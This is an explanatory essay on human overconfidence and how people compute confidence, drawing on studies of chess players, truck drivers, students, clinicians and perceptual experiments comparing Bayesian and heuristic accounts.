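Tournament chess players have better information about their own skill than almost anyone. Their results move their Elo rating, a published number based on how they have done against other rated players. In the standard version of the system, the difference between two ratings predicts how the players will do against each other:

expected share of the points = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−rating lead ÷ 400))

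A win is worth one point and a draw half a point. Two players with the same rating should each take 50% of the points, and a player rated 89 higher than their opponent should take about 63%.

Heck, Benjamin and colleagues (2025), in *Overconfidence Persists Despite Years of Accurate, Precise, Public, and Continuous Feedback*, surveyed 3,388 rated chess players from 22 countries, aged 5 to 88, who averaged 18.8 years of tournament experience. On average, players put their ability 89 points above their rating. UCLA Anderson Review's *Unflattering Facts Don't Dent Positive Self-Assessments* reports that about 60% thought their rating was too low, four times as many as thought it too high. Players also expected, on average, to win six games out of ten against someone with the same rating, which is close to what an 89-point lead would give them. Because the two questions produced similar overestimates,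 it is unlikely that players simply misunderstood one of them.

Some players must have been right that they were underrated, because ratings lag when players improve quickly. Heck and colleagues therefore checked the ratings again a year later. Only 11.3% of the overconfident players had reached the rating they had claimed.

The lowest-rated players overestimated themselves most, and the top players were about right. Regression to the mean may explain a little of that difference, since a player on a losing streak has a rating below their real strength. But a rating based on years of games reflects much less luck than a score on a 20-question test, and luck should roughly cancel out in the average overestimate of 89 points.

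An Elo rating compares a player with other players, so the error resembles overplacement more than overestimating a score. Players may also have been thinking of their best chess, without the blunders they make when short of time. That could explain why they claimed a higher rating, but it doesn't justify expecting to beat an equally rated opponent, who would also play better without blunders.

The survey is the best evidence that years of precise, public feedback don't remove overconfidence. It can't show whether that feedback reduces it, because the players stated their confidence only once and nobody knows how overconfident they were in their first season.

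### Truck drivers who forecast their own mileage

To see whether overconfidence shrinks with experience, Hoffman and Burks (2020), in *Worker overconfidence*, followed 895 newly trained drivers at a large American trucking firm that paid by the mile. Each week, around Tuesday, for up to two years, a message on the truck's computer asked drivers how many paid miles they expected to run in the next pay week. Overconfidence here is the forecast minus the miles actually driven.

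At first the drivers forecast, on average, about 500 miles a week too many, roughly a quarter of what they drove. After 100 weeks they were still forecasting 150 to 200 too many, so two years of experience had removed 60–70% of the error. Drivers overestimated in only 65% of weeks, and some were well calibrated while others were far too optimistic.

A driver's weekly mileage depends on weather, traffic, unloading delays and the loads the dispatcher assigns, so one week's total is weak evidence of a driver's average. If weekly miles vary around a steady average with a standard deviation of 700, the mean of 25 weeks will typically be within 700 ÷ √25 = 140 miles of that average. Like the learners in the disease task, drivers who relied only on their own record would therefore not have been overconfident as a group. But Hoffman and Burks estimate that drivers learned from their results much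 more slowly than they would have by following Bayes' rule.

The drivers did learn from their record, though. They raised their forecasts when their average mileage rose, and they gave the record more weight the longer they had been in the job. That counts against the strongest version of Park's theory, in which people ignore noisy results altogether.

Drivers may have been reporting what they hoped for, or what they would manage if nothing went wrong. The firm never saw their answers, so they had no reason to inflate them to impress a boss. Hoffman and Burks also ran an experiment with 272 drivers at a second firm, where randomly chosen drivers could earn up to $10 a week for accurate forecasts, and later up to $50. Neither payment had a statistically significant effect. The drivers in the comparison overestimated by about 250 miles on average, and the results do not rule out that the $10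 payment lowered forecasts by as much as 131 miles. Wishful reporting could therefore explain at most about half of the overconfidence.

A bigger worry is that on average only 28% of drivers answered in a given week, and 38% never answered. Hoffman and Burks found a similar pattern when they left out the drivers who never answered. They also checked whether quitting had distorted the results. The overconfident players in the first section's imaginary chess club gave up, but a trucker who forecast 100 more miles than another with the same record was about 6% less likely to quit. The drivers who remained were therefore more optimistic than those who had left, which could make overconfidence look more persistent than it was. But the gap also narrowed slowly, without closing, among drivers who stayed for at least 75 weeks.

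### Students who forecast their exam grades

A university course lasts months rather than years, but teachers can question nearly all the students. In *Grade Expectations*, Magnus and Peresetsky (2018) studied 592 second-year students in Moscow, apparently from the same statistics course as in their later work on the Dunning–Kruger pattern. The students took exams in October, December and March, each graded out of 100, and forecast their grade halfway through, with the same bonus for accuracy. About 97% gave a forecast.

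Magnus and Peresetsky conclude that overconfidence fell during the year and was smallest at the third exam, but the pattern in their yearly averages is less consistent. The error in the table is the average forecast minus the average grade, so a positive number means overconfidence.

| Year | Exam 1 grade | Error | Exam 2 grade | Error | Exam 3 grade | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 40.8 | −4.3 | 48.4 | +0.4 | 47.8 | +0.7 |
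| 2012 | 33.9 | +9.2 | 34.5 | +8.4 | 41.4 | −3.6 |
| 2013 | 33.9 | +5.1 | 47.5 | −7.0 | 39.0 | +2.7 |
| 2014 | 40.2 | −5.5 | 27.4 | +10.7 | 38.2 | −0.2 |
| 2015 | 28.1 | +10.8 | 32.7 | +5.9 | 38.6 | −1.1 |
| All | 35.3 | +2.9 | 36.9 | +4.1 | 40.3 | −0.2 |

Average overconfidence rose slightly between the first exam and the second, then disappeared at the third. But whether a class was overconfident depended mostly on how hard its exam was. Whenever the average grade was below 35, students' forecasts were at least five points too high. When it was above 40, their forecasts were about right or too low. The hard–easy effect appeared again, even though the students had already seen half of the exam. None of the third exams was as hard as the hardest of the earlier ones, so the forecasts might have improved even if the students had learned nothing about themselves.

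Students needed at least 25 on the third exam to pass the course, and the bonus point could raise a 24 to a pass. Some weak students therefore forecast 24 or 25 regardless of what they expected to score.

Magnus and Peresetsky also measured each student's confidence as the part of their forecast that earlier grades and homework couldn't explain. Men whose October forecast was ten points higher than their record warranted were still about 3.5 points too high in December, and women about 1.9. They interpret the drop as learning, but some of it must be regression to the mean, because a forecast partly reflects a student's mood on the day. Since part of the gap carried over, some students remained more confident than others with the same record. This measure always averages zero across the class, so it can't show whether the class as a whole was overconfident.

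The comparison between men and women is better evidence of adjustment. At the first exam, men forecast scores about five points higher than women with the same record did, and by the third exam the gap was less than three points.

Other classroom studies have mixed results. Magnus and Peresetsky cite two in which students' expectations became more accurate as the course went on, and three in which students didn't adjust, including one by Nathaniel Foster and colleagues, whose students took 13 consecutive exams in educational psychology. Magnus and Peresetsky suggest that the courses differed. Each exam in Foster's course covered a new topic, while each exam in their own built on the last, so students could predict their next grade better from earlier ones. That is plausible, but students who have been too optimistic about a dozen unrelated topics also have evidence that they tend to be too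 optimistic.

### Dental students in their first year with children

The truckers and exam students showed nothing like a valley of despair, but Surdilović, Adtani and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of the Dunning-Kruger Effects among Dental Students*, report a dip that looks more like one. They questioned 133 final-year dental students in the United Arab Emirates in September, January and May, during their first clinical training with children. The students said whether they were not, moderately or highly confident about communication, diagnosis and treating the pulp of a tooth. Two supervisors rated them on the same skills at the same times.

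The share of students who were highly confident about pulp treatment fell from 35% in September to 24% in January, then rose to 86% in May. The share who were not confident went from 14% to 47% to 5%. Confidence in communication and diagnosis followed the same pattern. Meanwhile, supervisors gave steadily more students the top rating. Surdilović and colleagues attribute the dip to harder and more varied cases, from which students learned what they couldn't do.

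Their explanation may be right, but these students were not novices. They had already treated adults for some time, so their September confidence may have rested on skills that transferred badly. January was also the end of a semester, and there was no comparison group to show whether tired students become less confident about everything. In all three skills, no student was more confident in January than in September, or less confident in May than in September. This is strange, because inconsistency in answering a three-point question would normally produce a few exceptions.

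The study can't show whether the gap closed either, because the two ratings aren't on the same scale. A student who says "highly confident" isn't stating a probability, while a supervisor's top rating meant that the student had worked safely without help. The order of the students can still be compared, and those who rated themselves higher generally got higher ratings from supervisors at all three times. In September and January their confidence was therefore a reasonable guide to who was better, even as its average level moved in the opposite direction from their skill.

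### Who is most overconfident about science?

The remaining evidence compares people who know more with people who know less, so it can't show that anybody's confidence changed. The surveys of financial literacy have the same limitation.

*Intermediate levels of scientific knowledge are associated with overconfidence and negative attitudes* (Lackner et al., 2023) is the study behind the claim that people with middling knowledge of science are the most overconfident. It combines four large surveys from Europe and the United States over 30 years. The surveys didn't ask people how sure they were, so Lackner and colleagues treated a wrong answer as a sign of overconfidence and "don't know" as a sign of its absence.

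This measure avoids the vagueness of rating scales, but it can create a peak in overconfidence at intermediate levels of knowledge. One of the surveys had 13 true-or-false questions and measured knowledge as the share a person got right, according to an earlier version of the paper, *Some scientific knowledge is a dangerous thing* (2019). Someone who knows nothing scores 0 by answering "don't know" every time, but gets about 6.5 right and 6.5 wrong by guessing every time. The guesser is then counted among people with intermediate knowledge and looks very overconfident.

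Guessing has less effect on people who know a lot, since someone who knows 12 of the 13 answers has only one left to guess. The low scorers must then be mostly people who admitted they didn't know, the middle group will include many bold guessers, and the top group will make few errors. Overconfidence would peak in the middle group even if willingness to guess were unrelated to knowledge.

Here, as in Kruger and Dunning's quartile plots, the same test measures both skill and overconfidence. But the distortion is in the opposite direction, because rewarding guesses makes the lowest scorers look the least overconfident. A second test of the same kind wouldn't help, because bold guessers would gain points on that too. Subtracting the number of wrong answers from the number of right ones would help, because someone who guessed every answer on a true-or-false test would then average zero.

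The example shows that guessing could produce the peak, but not that it produced all of it. People don't guess blindly, and someone who half-remembers some science may really feel surer than someone who remembers none. LIP, the Portuguese physics laboratory where some of the research took place, cautions in its press release that the measure may not work for other topics and that the study doesn't establish causes.

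### Do experts know when they are wrong?

Lakhlifi, Lejeune and colleagues (2023), in *Illusion of knowledge in statistics among clinicians*, tested 898 French-speaking medical students, residents and physicians on statistics that doctors need. Participants, who had volunteered for a quiz advertised as challenging, judged whether 12 statements about vaccine efficacy and p-values were true and marked their confidence on a sliding scale. Confidence rose faster than knowledge. Among people who got seven of the 12 right, one more than expected from guessing, average confidence was 80 out of 100.

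Another question asked for the chance that a patient who tests positive for COVID-19 has the disease. The test detected 90% of infected people and gave a negative result to 99% of uninfected people. The figures imply that about 40 people in 10,000 were infected, so 36 infected people would test positive along with about 100 uninfected ones. The answer is 36 out of 136, or 26%. Only 15% of participants came close, but median confidence was 80 out of 100. The most common mistake was to answer about 90%, the share of infected people that the test detects. As on the compound interest question, participants confidently applied a wrong rule. The 10% of participants with more training in mathematics or research did no better on this question.

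Participants had some awareness of their errors on the 12 statements, as their median confidence was 88 for right answers and 67 for wrong ones. But the difference shrank as people knew more, from 32.5 points among those with three right answers to 14.2 among those with eight, and the better performers were more confident in their wrong answers.

Han and Dunning (2024), in *Metaknowledge of Experts Versus Nonexperts*, studied experts in climate science, psychological statistics and investment. On average, the experts were less overconfident than other people. According to *The Overconfidence Game*, a summary by the John Templeton Foundation, which funded the research, this was because experts got more answers right and were justifiably sure of those. They were at least as confident in their wrong answers as non-experts were in theirs. Han and Dunning conclude that expertise "conceals awareness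 of what one does not know".

Han and Dunning's result is less worrying than it sounds, because it is compatible with a closing gap between average confidence and average accuracy. When Ruth's accuracy and confidence both rose from 60% to 90%, she stayed perfectly calibrated but became much surer of her one remaining mistake than she had been of the earlier four. We should expect anyone who is usually right, and can't tell which answers are the exceptions, to be confident when wrong. The result does show that metacognitive sensitivity needn't improve with knowledge, so an expert may have no warning of a rare error.

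Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning (2024), in *Does expertise protect against overclaiming false knowledge?*, found that people who know more about a topic are less likely to claim knowledge of things that don't exist, while people who merely see themselves as experts are more likely to. This may explain why students in the introductory finance course claimed to know more invented terms after a semester. A first course may raise students' opinion of their expertise before it teaches them enough to reject a plausible invented term.

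### What students know about politics

Studies of people who know little about politics have produced opposite results. Hall and Smith (2025), in *They Know What They Know and It Ain’t Much*, tested whether an intervention would reduce overconfidence among undergraduates in an introductory politics course, but found little overconfidence to reduce. The students knew little about politics and said so, as PsyPost's *Study finds little evidence of the Dunning-Kruger effect in political knowledge* reports. In another study, described in PsyPost's *People with the least political knowledge tend to be the most overconfident*, people generally overestimated how they had done on a test, and the lowest scorers did so most.

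According to PsyPost, Hall and Smith explain their result by saying that they asked a different question. People estimating their score on a test they have just taken tend to assume they did better than average, while people rating their knowledge of politics in general may think of everything they have never read about. If so, the same student could look overconfident or realistic depending on the question, and a researcher who changed the question between the start and end of a course could mistake the effect of that change for learning.

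Jansa, Ringsmuth and Smith (2025), in *Calibrating Confidence*, give some evidence that the gap between confidence and knowledge closes. After an introductory course on American government, students had more political knowledge and more confidence in it, and their confidence may have matched their knowledge better than before. This is the opposite of what happened with the invented finance terms. But Jansa and colleagues compared confidence with knowledge, whereas the finance study tested whether people claimed knowledge that nobody could have.

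### Why years of feedback are not enough

The chess players and truckers received accurate feedback on their performance, but not directly on their confidence. A chess rating doesn't measure whether a player expects too much. Nobody at the trucking firm told drivers that their last ten forecasts were too high, and Hoffman and Burks think such feedback might have made the overconfidence less persistent. When they told drivers at the second firm that truckers tend to be overconfident, forecasts fell somewhat, but the effect seemed to fade.

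Feedback can also lower people's confidence in their correct answers. In *Improving medical residents' self-assessment of their diagnostic accuracy*, 34 residents received feedback while diagnosing cases and 35 did not. Over 12 cases the residents were overconfident by an average of 18 points out of 100, and feedback made no significant difference to this. Residents who got feedback were less sure of their correct diagnoses than the others, but just as sure of their wrong ones. This finding comes from an exploratory analysis of a small group, but it suggests that telling people they make mistakes may just make them hesitant if they can't tell which answers are wrong.

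People may also forget unwelcome results. Hoffman and Burks describe a study by David Huffman and colleagues in which store managers predicted how they would rank in a contest on quarterly performance. Managers with two or more years in the job were still overconfident. Those who had done well in an earlier contest remembered it accurately, but those who had done badly tended to remember doing better. A manager could therefore get accurate feedback for ten years and still base the next forecast on an inflated memory of past results.

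Park and Santos-Pinto (2010), in *Overconfidence in Tournaments*, asked chess and poker players to predict how they would place in a tournament. Both groups overestimated how well they would do. The chess players' predictions were still informative about their actual results, while the poker players' were no better than random guesses with an optimistic bias. Poker players know less about their opponents' ability, and because a good player often loses to a lucky one, it is easier for them to explain away a bad result.

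Practice can also push errors in predicting score and rank in opposite directions. Practice makes a task easier, and in Moore and Healy's quizzes, people overestimated their scores less on easier questions but overestimated their rank more. A learner may therefore overestimate her score less with practice while increasingly overestimating her rank, so studies of scores could show the gap between confidence and skill closing while studies of rank show it growing. *Unskilled and optimistic* describes people who overestimate how well they will do even though they know how their skill compares with others'.

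Finally, the people who remain in a study are not a random sample of those who started. Magnus and Peresetsky began with 964 students and analysed 592, leaving out those who had missed an exam, had failed the course the year before or had not given all three forecasts. The same 592 sat every exam, so the exclusions can't have created a false decline, but the sample lacks students whose overconfidence led them to give up. The chess players are an even more selected group. If players who become less confident after losing tend to quit, as truckers with low forecasts did, people still competing after 19 years will include unusually many optimists. The average chess beginner who kept playing that long might be overconfident by less than 89 points.

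## Do people compute confidence by a rule of thumb?

Truck drivers with two years of weekly mileage to go on still forecast too many miles, so they can't have been relying on their record alone. Psychologists have tried to find out what people do rely on by studying much smaller decisions in the laboratory, such as whether a patch of dots is drifting left or right. There they can control how much evidence a person has for each answer and see how confidence changes with it. Some researchers think that people unconsciously calculate the probability that they are right. Others think that people use a shortcut, which usually gives much the same result but sometimes makes them too sure. If they do, a learner could be overconfident in a single answer before she has any record to misremember.

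### Confidence as a probability

On the Bayesian account, confidence is the probability that the chosen answer is right, given the evidence and the person's prior beliefs. Sanders, Hangya and Kepecs (2016), in *Signatures of a statistical computation in the human sense of confidence*, write this as

confidence = P(choice is right | percept, choice)

The vertical bar means "given", and the percept is the evidence as it appears to the person, errors included.

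Suppose a student is learning to tell rooks from crows. She looks at a bird, and its features give her some evidence for each species, which we can score in points: 5 for rook and 3 for crow. She chooses rook. How sure she should be depends on how such scores usually behave. Say that the two species are equally common and that the correct one scores 2 points more than the other on average. Each score also varies randomly along a bell curve, because of poor light or an odd angle, with a standard deviation of 2 points (a variance of 4). Bayes' rule then gives

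confidence = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−average lead × actual lead ÷ noise variance))

which is 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−2 × 2 ÷ 4)), or 73%.

If another bird scored 9 for rook and 7 for crow, the student should again be 73% sure, because the lead is still 2 points. *Confidence Is Detection-Like in High-Dimensional Spaces* explains that the total amount of evidence should not matter when someone is choosing between two symmetrical options. The reliability of the evidence does matter. If the light were worse and the noise variance were 8 instead of 4, the same lead would justify only 62% confidence. To follow the formula, the student has to know how noisy her evidence is.

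### Clicks in each ear

Sanders and colleagues simulated a person who follows the formula exactly, then looked for the same patterns in real people. Five participants heard a stream of clicks in each ear, said which stream was faster and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. After two hours of training, they made 22,427 decisions in total and found out after each one whether they were right.

The simulated person grew more confident in right answers as the difference between the streams increased, but less confident in wrong ones. Errors happen when noise tips the listener's impression to the wrong side. If the streams differ a lot, noise can usually tip it only slightly, so the impression is weak. If the streams hardly differ, noise can easily create a strong impression in either direction. All five listeners showed both patterns.

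When the two streams were equally fast, the simulated person was 75% confident on average, although every answer was a guess. A listener can't tell that the streams are equal because noise always makes one seem faster, by a little or a lot, so the formula gives confidence values spread evenly between 50% and 100%. The real listeners gave these trials an average rating of about 3, the middle of the scale.

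Judged on these trials alone, the simulated person would seem overconfident by 25 points, but over the whole experiment her confidence matched her accuracy because she was underconfident on easier trials. We should therefore expect at least part of the hard–easy effect even from a rational person who can't tell which questions are hard. The 75% figure depends on the trials ranging evenly from impossible to very easy, so it wouldn't apply to a test on which every question is hard and the person knows it.

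In a second experiment, 27 people with no training judged which of two countries had more inhabitants, without feedback. Their ratings followed the same patterns. When they gave the top rating, they were right 78.6% of the time.

That may sound like overconfidence, which the method wasn't designed to detect. Sanders and colleagues adjusted the simulated ratings so that each number came up as often as it did in the real person's ratings, so the simulated ratings could have fitted someone who gave a 5 to nearly every answer as well as someone more cautious. The experiments show that people are surer of the answers a Bayesian would be surer of, which is evidence about metacognitive sensitivity more than calibration.

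They also don't prove that people calculate a probability. Adler and Ma (2018), in *Comparing Bayesian and non-Bayesian accounts of human confidence reports*, point out that the stimuli varied in only one way. A listener who hears a bigger difference is more likely to be right, so someone who rated the size of the difference would give the same ratings as someone who worked out the probability. Rausch and Zehetleitner (2019), in *The folded X-pattern is not necessarily a statistical signature of decision confidence*, add that Bayesian confidence doesn't always fall on wrong answers as the evidence gets clearer. It rises on both right and wrong answers if people can also tell how clear the evidence is on a particular trial.

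### Two shortcuts

A person who wanted to avoid the calculation could use the lead itself as a measure of confidence. This is the balance-of-evidence rule:

confidence = evidence for the chosen option − evidence for the other option

The response-congruent rule is simpler still, because it leaves out the other option:

confidence = evidence for the chosen option

Neither rule produces a probability, so a person would need cutoffs to turn the result into a rating ("above 4 points, say very sure"). Other rules fall in between, such as counting the opposing evidence at half its weight. The table applies all these rules to the student's two birds.

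| | Rook 5, crow 3 | Rook 9, crow 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Balance of evidence | 2 | 2 |
| Response-congruent | 5 | 9 |
| Opposing evidence at half weight | 3.5 | 5.5 |
| Bayesian, equally noisy evidence | 73% | 73% |
| Bayesian, second bird's evidence twice as noisy | 73% | 62% |

As long as the noise stays the same, the balance rule ranks answers in the same order as the Bayesian formula. The response-congruent rule makes the student more confident about the second bird, though she is no more likely to be right and may be less likely.

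Such a rule would produce positive evidence bias, in which evidence for the chosen answer affects confidence more than evidence against it. In *The construction of confidence in a perceptual decision*, Zylberberg, Barttfeld and Sigman (2012) looked for this bias by checking which small random fluctuations in a moving display were associated with people's choices and which with their confidence. According to Rahnev's summary, choices depended on the evidence for both options, but confidence depended only on the evidence for the chosen one.

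*Paradoxical evidence weighting in confidence judgments for detection and discrimination* describes a proposal that people ignore half the evidence because they treat the question "am I right?" like the question "is something there?" Outside the laboratory, the two usually have the same answer. A student can usually identify a bird that she sees clearly, and she seldom has strong evidence for two species at once. But when the experimenters asked people only whether anything was there, people showed the opposite bias, giving evidence of presence a negative weight where it should have had a positive one. A general habit of trusting the strongest evidence would not produce that bias.

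If people lean towards the response-congruent rule, it could help explain why learning more facts raises confidence more than accuracy, as it did for the clinicians in Oskamp's study. A clinician who reads further into a file may go from five reasons for her diagnosis and three against it to nine for and seven against. The rule would make her more confident because it counts only the reasons for her diagnosis. But no one has tested the rule on material of that kind, and nearly all the evidence for it comes from simple displays.

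### Stronger displays, same accuracy

The standard test is to increase the evidence for both options while keeping accuracy fixed. In an experiment by Koizumi and colleagues that Rahnev describes, people saw two sets of stripes laid over each other, one tilted left and one tilted right, and judged which had the higher contrast. People were equally accurate whether both sets had high contrast or both had low contrast, but they were more confident when both had high contrast.

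Many experiments have since found the same. In *Dissociating Perceptual Confidence from Discrimination Accuracy Reveals No Influence of Metacognitive Awareness*, 15 observers gave higher confidence ratings to stronger displays, although the data favoured equal accuracy over unequal accuracy by nine to one. They also answered about 30 milliseconds faster on the stronger displays, so the ease of the decision may have raised their confidence, as it may have for beginners diagnosing invented diseases.

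*Visual attention modulates the integration of goal-relevant evidence and not value* makes it unlikely that people are just surer when there is more to see. Participants saw two circles of dots and chose the one with more dots or, in a second task, the one with fewer. A larger total number of dots made them more confident in the first task and less confident in the second. The response-congruent rule predicts this, because dots are evidence for a circle in the first task and against it in the second.

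*The Impact of Evidence Reliability on Sensitivity and Bias in Decision Confidence*, however, reports that people were less confident when the evidence was strong but variable than when it was weak but consistent, although the two conditions were equally difficult. De Gardelle and Mamassian (2015), in *Weighting Mean and Variability during Confidence Judgments*, made a similar comparison with moving dots. Some people were more confident about one kind of display and some about the other, and each person had the same preference a week later. This suggests that people don't all use the same simple rule.

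### Ignoring the noise

Rahnev doubts that people ignore opposing evidence at all. He simulates a person judging which of two circles has more dots. The circles have 100 and 80 dots in an easy version and 100 and 99 in a hard one, and the simulation adds random error to each circle's apparent number. Accuracy falls from 83% in the easy version to 52% in the hard one. If the simulated person is "highly confident" whenever the chosen circle seems to have more than 110 dots, high confidence rises from 27% of trials to 43%, whereas real people are less confident in the hard version. If confidence instead depends on how many more dots the chosen circle seems to have than the other, high confidence falls from 64% to 48%, in line with real people.

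Shekhar and Rahnev compared 13 models, and the response-congruent rule ranked 12th, 11th and 2nd in three experiments. It did well only in the one where people became surer of their wrong answers as the task got easier. The rule always produces this pattern, but many experiments don't show it.

Rahnev prefers another explanation for the stronger displays, which he calls variance neglect. Making a display stronger may increase both the evidence and the noise in a person's impression, and people don't fully allow for the extra noise. In the rook and crow example, if the average lead is 2 points and each score has a standard deviation of 2, a student who picks the higher score will be right 76% of the time. If large, vivid photographs double both the average lead and the standard deviation to 4, she will still be right 76% of the time, but the leads will be twice as large. If she says "very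 sure" whenever the lead exceeds 4 points, she will say it for 26% of the ordinary photographs and 58% of the vivid ones. A Bayesian would raise the cutoff to 8 points for the vivid photographs and be very sure of 26% in both sets.

This student uses the balance rule and weighs opposing evidence in full. She would still appear to an experimenter to have a positive evidence bias, because stronger evidence on both sides makes her more confident but no more accurate. Variance neglect requires only that people adjust too little for noise, and Rahnev cites experiments in which they adjusted for large differences, but not enough. He and his colleagues have also found the pattern in artificial neural networks, whose internal evidence can be inspected. Rahnev was one of the first to propose variance neglect, so his review isn't neutral, but his dot example is a serious problem for the strict response-congruent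 rule.

A test with more than two options supports the same conclusion. Shekhar, Fung and colleagues (2025), in *Using artificial neural networks to reveal the human confidence computation*, asked 60 people to identify noisy handwritten digits from 1 to 8 and rate their confidence. They used a neural network to estimate how much evidence each image gave for each digit, then compared seven possible rules for turning that evidence into confidence. The rule that fitted people's ratings best used the difference in evidence between the two best-supported digits. The response-congruent rule fitted much worse, and the Bayesian probability that the chosen digit was correct fitted worst.

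The ranking depends on the network's evidence resembling a person's, and in one respect it didn't. Under every rule, the network's confidence was higher when accuracy took priority than when speed did, whereas people's confidence hardly changed.

### When a tilt means different things

To separate the Bayesian account from its rivals, researchers need a task in which the same evidence should lead to different answers depending on how reliable it is. Adler and Ma built one. A line appeared briefly on a screen, and people had to say which of two categories it came from. Lines in the narrow category were nearly horizontal, with a standard deviation of 3 degrees around horizontal. Lines in the wide category had the same average but a standard deviation of 12 degrees. (A second task, in which the categories tilted in different directions, was more conventional.)

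Suppose a line looks tilted by 8 degrees. If the person sees it perfectly, Bayes' rule gives an 88% chance that it came from the wide category, since narrow-category lines rarely tilt that far. If the line is so faint that her impression has a standard error of 10 degrees, the narrow category is slightly more likely (56%), because that error alone could easily make a horizontal line look tilted. A person who ignored how faint the line was would give the same answer with the same confidence in both cases.

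The 11 participants took blur into account, since models that made no allowance for it fitted their answers badly. Rules in which the cutoffs between ratings move as the blur increases, along a straight line or a curve, fitted better than the Bayesian models. These rules approximate the Bayesian answer without working out a probability. They fitted better in three experiments, including one in which people chose first and rated their confidence afterwards. Aitchison, Bang and colleagues (2015), in *Doubly Bayesian Analysis of Confidence in Perceptual Decision-Making*, had found that people looked more Bayesian when they gave their choice and their confidence separately.

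The margin was about 1,400 units, on a scale where 5 is usually considered very strong evidence. But that total covers some 47,500 decisions, so the better rule made each response only about 3% more probable on average. Adler and Ma conclude that the purest form of the Bayesian account doesn't describe people's ratings particularly well, though they accept that others might call the same behaviour "approximately Bayesian".

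They also tested a model in which a person reasons by Bayes' rule but misjudges how noisy her own vision is. This model closed nearly four fifths of the gap to the best heuristic. Much of what looks like a rule of thumb in this task could therefore be sound reasoning from a wrong estimate of one's own visual noise.

The results of this task are also evidence against the response-congruent rule. A line tilted by 30 degrees is unusual even for the wide category, so it fits that category less well than a line tilted by 10 degrees. But people were more confident about the 30-degree line, presumably because it could hardly belong to the narrow category, so they were paying attention to evidence against the category they didn't choose.

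### Cues that aren't evidence

People may also base their confidence on something other than the evidence for their answer. *Dual strategies in human confidence judgments* (Bertana, Chetverikov and colleagues, 2020) compared a Bayesian observer with one who judges confidence from how noisy the picture looks. Participants reported the orientation of a stimulus and their confidence in the estimate. For any given orientation, they were more confident when their estimates were more precise, as a Bayesian observer would be. But they were more confident about diagonals than about vertical and horizontal orientations, even though people judge diagonals less precisely.

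Bertana and colleagues attribute the reversal to the second strategy. People presumably notice scatter more easily around orientations they see precisely, so the picture looks worse to them at the orientations they judge better. A Bayesian observer who knew how precise her perception was would not make this mistake.

People's confidence seems more rational in hearing tasks. *Task-optimized models of sensory uncertainty reproduce human confidence judgments* describes experiments in which people located sounds or judged their pitch and bet on their answers. The bets closely followed how uncertain a listener should have been, as estimated by a model trained on the same tasks. Whether people seem rational may depend on whether the task contains a misleading cue.

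Films contain many cues. In *Confidence in naturalistic decision making*, Shekhar, Cleeremans and Rahnev (2026) showed 195 clips from 30 films to 57 online participants, who typed answers to a question about each clip and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Another 58 people chose from three answers instead of typing their own. The table shows what went with higher or lower confidence, and whether accuracy rose or fell with it.

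| Feature of the clip | Confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| How exciting it was | Highest for moderately exciting clips | Highest for the calmest and most exciting |
| Its position among the clips from the same film | Highest for early and late clips | No reliable effect |
| Number of people on screen | Fell as the number rose | No reliable effect |
| Clips shown in reverse order | Lower, but only for people typing answers | No reliable effect |

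People could plausibly use the number of people on screen as a rule of thumb for confidence, since a crowded scene looks harder to follow. A clip's position matters for a different reason: someone who has seen several clips from a film has expectations, or priors, about its characters and story. The effect of reversing the order did not appear in the second experiment and may have been due to chance.

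These influences were small. Confidence was 34 to 40 points higher for right answers than for wrong ones, but it fell by less than one point with each step up in the number of people. The questions also differed between clips, so those about the moderately exciting clips may have seemed easy for other reasons. Most participants were underconfident. In the first experiment, participants were right 81% of the time and their confidence averaged 75%, which is consistent with the hard–easy effect on a fairly easy task.

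Rahnev's review has further examples. People are more confident in an answer if the question before it was easy, even when the two questions belong to different tasks and accuracy is unchanged. This is hard to reconcile with the eyewitness research, in which question order hardly affected confidence in a particular answer. Adding a third option that is obviously wrong can also raise confidence without raising accuracy. Neither shortcut explains this effect, because the third option doesn't change the evidence for the best answer or its lead over the runner-up.

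### How often do confidence and accuracy come apart?

Rahnev writes that confidence and accuracy almost always move together in practice, and that the exceptions are often moderate in size. He gives no percentage for how often they occur. More than 50 studies of perception have reported exceptions in the past 15 years, but that count is weak evidence of how common they are in everyday judgement, because the researchers were usually trying to produce them.

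He doesn't dismiss the exceptions as artefacts, and some obvious artefacts can't explain them. A person who habitually gives high ratings would do so in both conditions of an experiment, so the habit can't explain a difference between them. Random inconsistency in ratings can't either, because it averages out over many trials.

The design of the experiments could still account for part of the effect. Experimenters usually mix the two conditions at random, and Rahnev has shown that this makes people's cutoffs for the two more similar. This lowers confidence in one condition and raises it in the other without changing accuracy. The student with the vivid photographs might choose a better cutoff if she saw nothing else for a week. Several of the less common effects rest on one or two papers whose results nobody has independently replicated.

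Even a solid exception doesn't show that people aren't Bayesian. Someone who doesn't know that strong displays are noisier can apply Bayes' rule correctly and still be too confident when judging them. Rahnev argues that nearly all the known exceptions could come from incomplete information, reasonable assumptions or limited mental capacity. This makes the Bayesian account hard to refute with experiments that only compare average confidence in two conditions. Adler and Ma's approach is a stricter test because each rival account has to predict every response.

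### Practised observers

Most of these experiments used people who had finished learning. Adler and Ma's participants each did 2,880 practice trials to learn the categories, and the analysis left those trials out. The click listeners made about 4,500 decisions each, and their accuracy and confidence stayed steady throughout. Researchers test people after they have learned the task because a model of confidence is much easier to fit when skill isn't changing. The people comparing countries and watching film clips had no special training, but they had been hearing about countries and following stories for most of their lives.

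Unlike a practised observer, a beginner such as the student with the birds still has to learn both what rooks look like and how far she can trust her impressions of them. If she assumes a noise variance of 4 when it is really 8, she will be 73% sure when she should be 62% sure, even if she calculates correctly. We can't learn from experiments on practised observers what a beginner assumes about her own reliability, or how quickly she corrects that assumption.

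## Is confidence itself learned?

The claim that confidence is learned can mean two things. It can mean that years of experience have shaped how people turn evidence into confidence. The student learning to tell rooks from crows trusts a clear view of a bird because, all her life, she has usually been right about what she could see clearly. It can also mean that people build their confidence in a new task from their results on that task. If the student has got eight of her last ten birds right, she will be fairly sure of the next one.

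A student's confidence may come from both old habits of seeing and her own results, but the two lead to different mistakes. Old habits may make her misjudge a new task from the start. A lucky streak can also mislead her, but more practice should correct that.

### Networks that predict whether they are right

Testing whether experience alone could give a learner the same biases as people requires controlling everything the learner has ever seen, which is possible only with a machine. In *Natural statistics support a rational account of confidence biases*, Webb, Miyoshi and colleagues (2023) used artificial neural networks, which are programs made of layers of simple connected units. Training adjusts the strength of the connections, example by example, until the outputs are close to the right answers.

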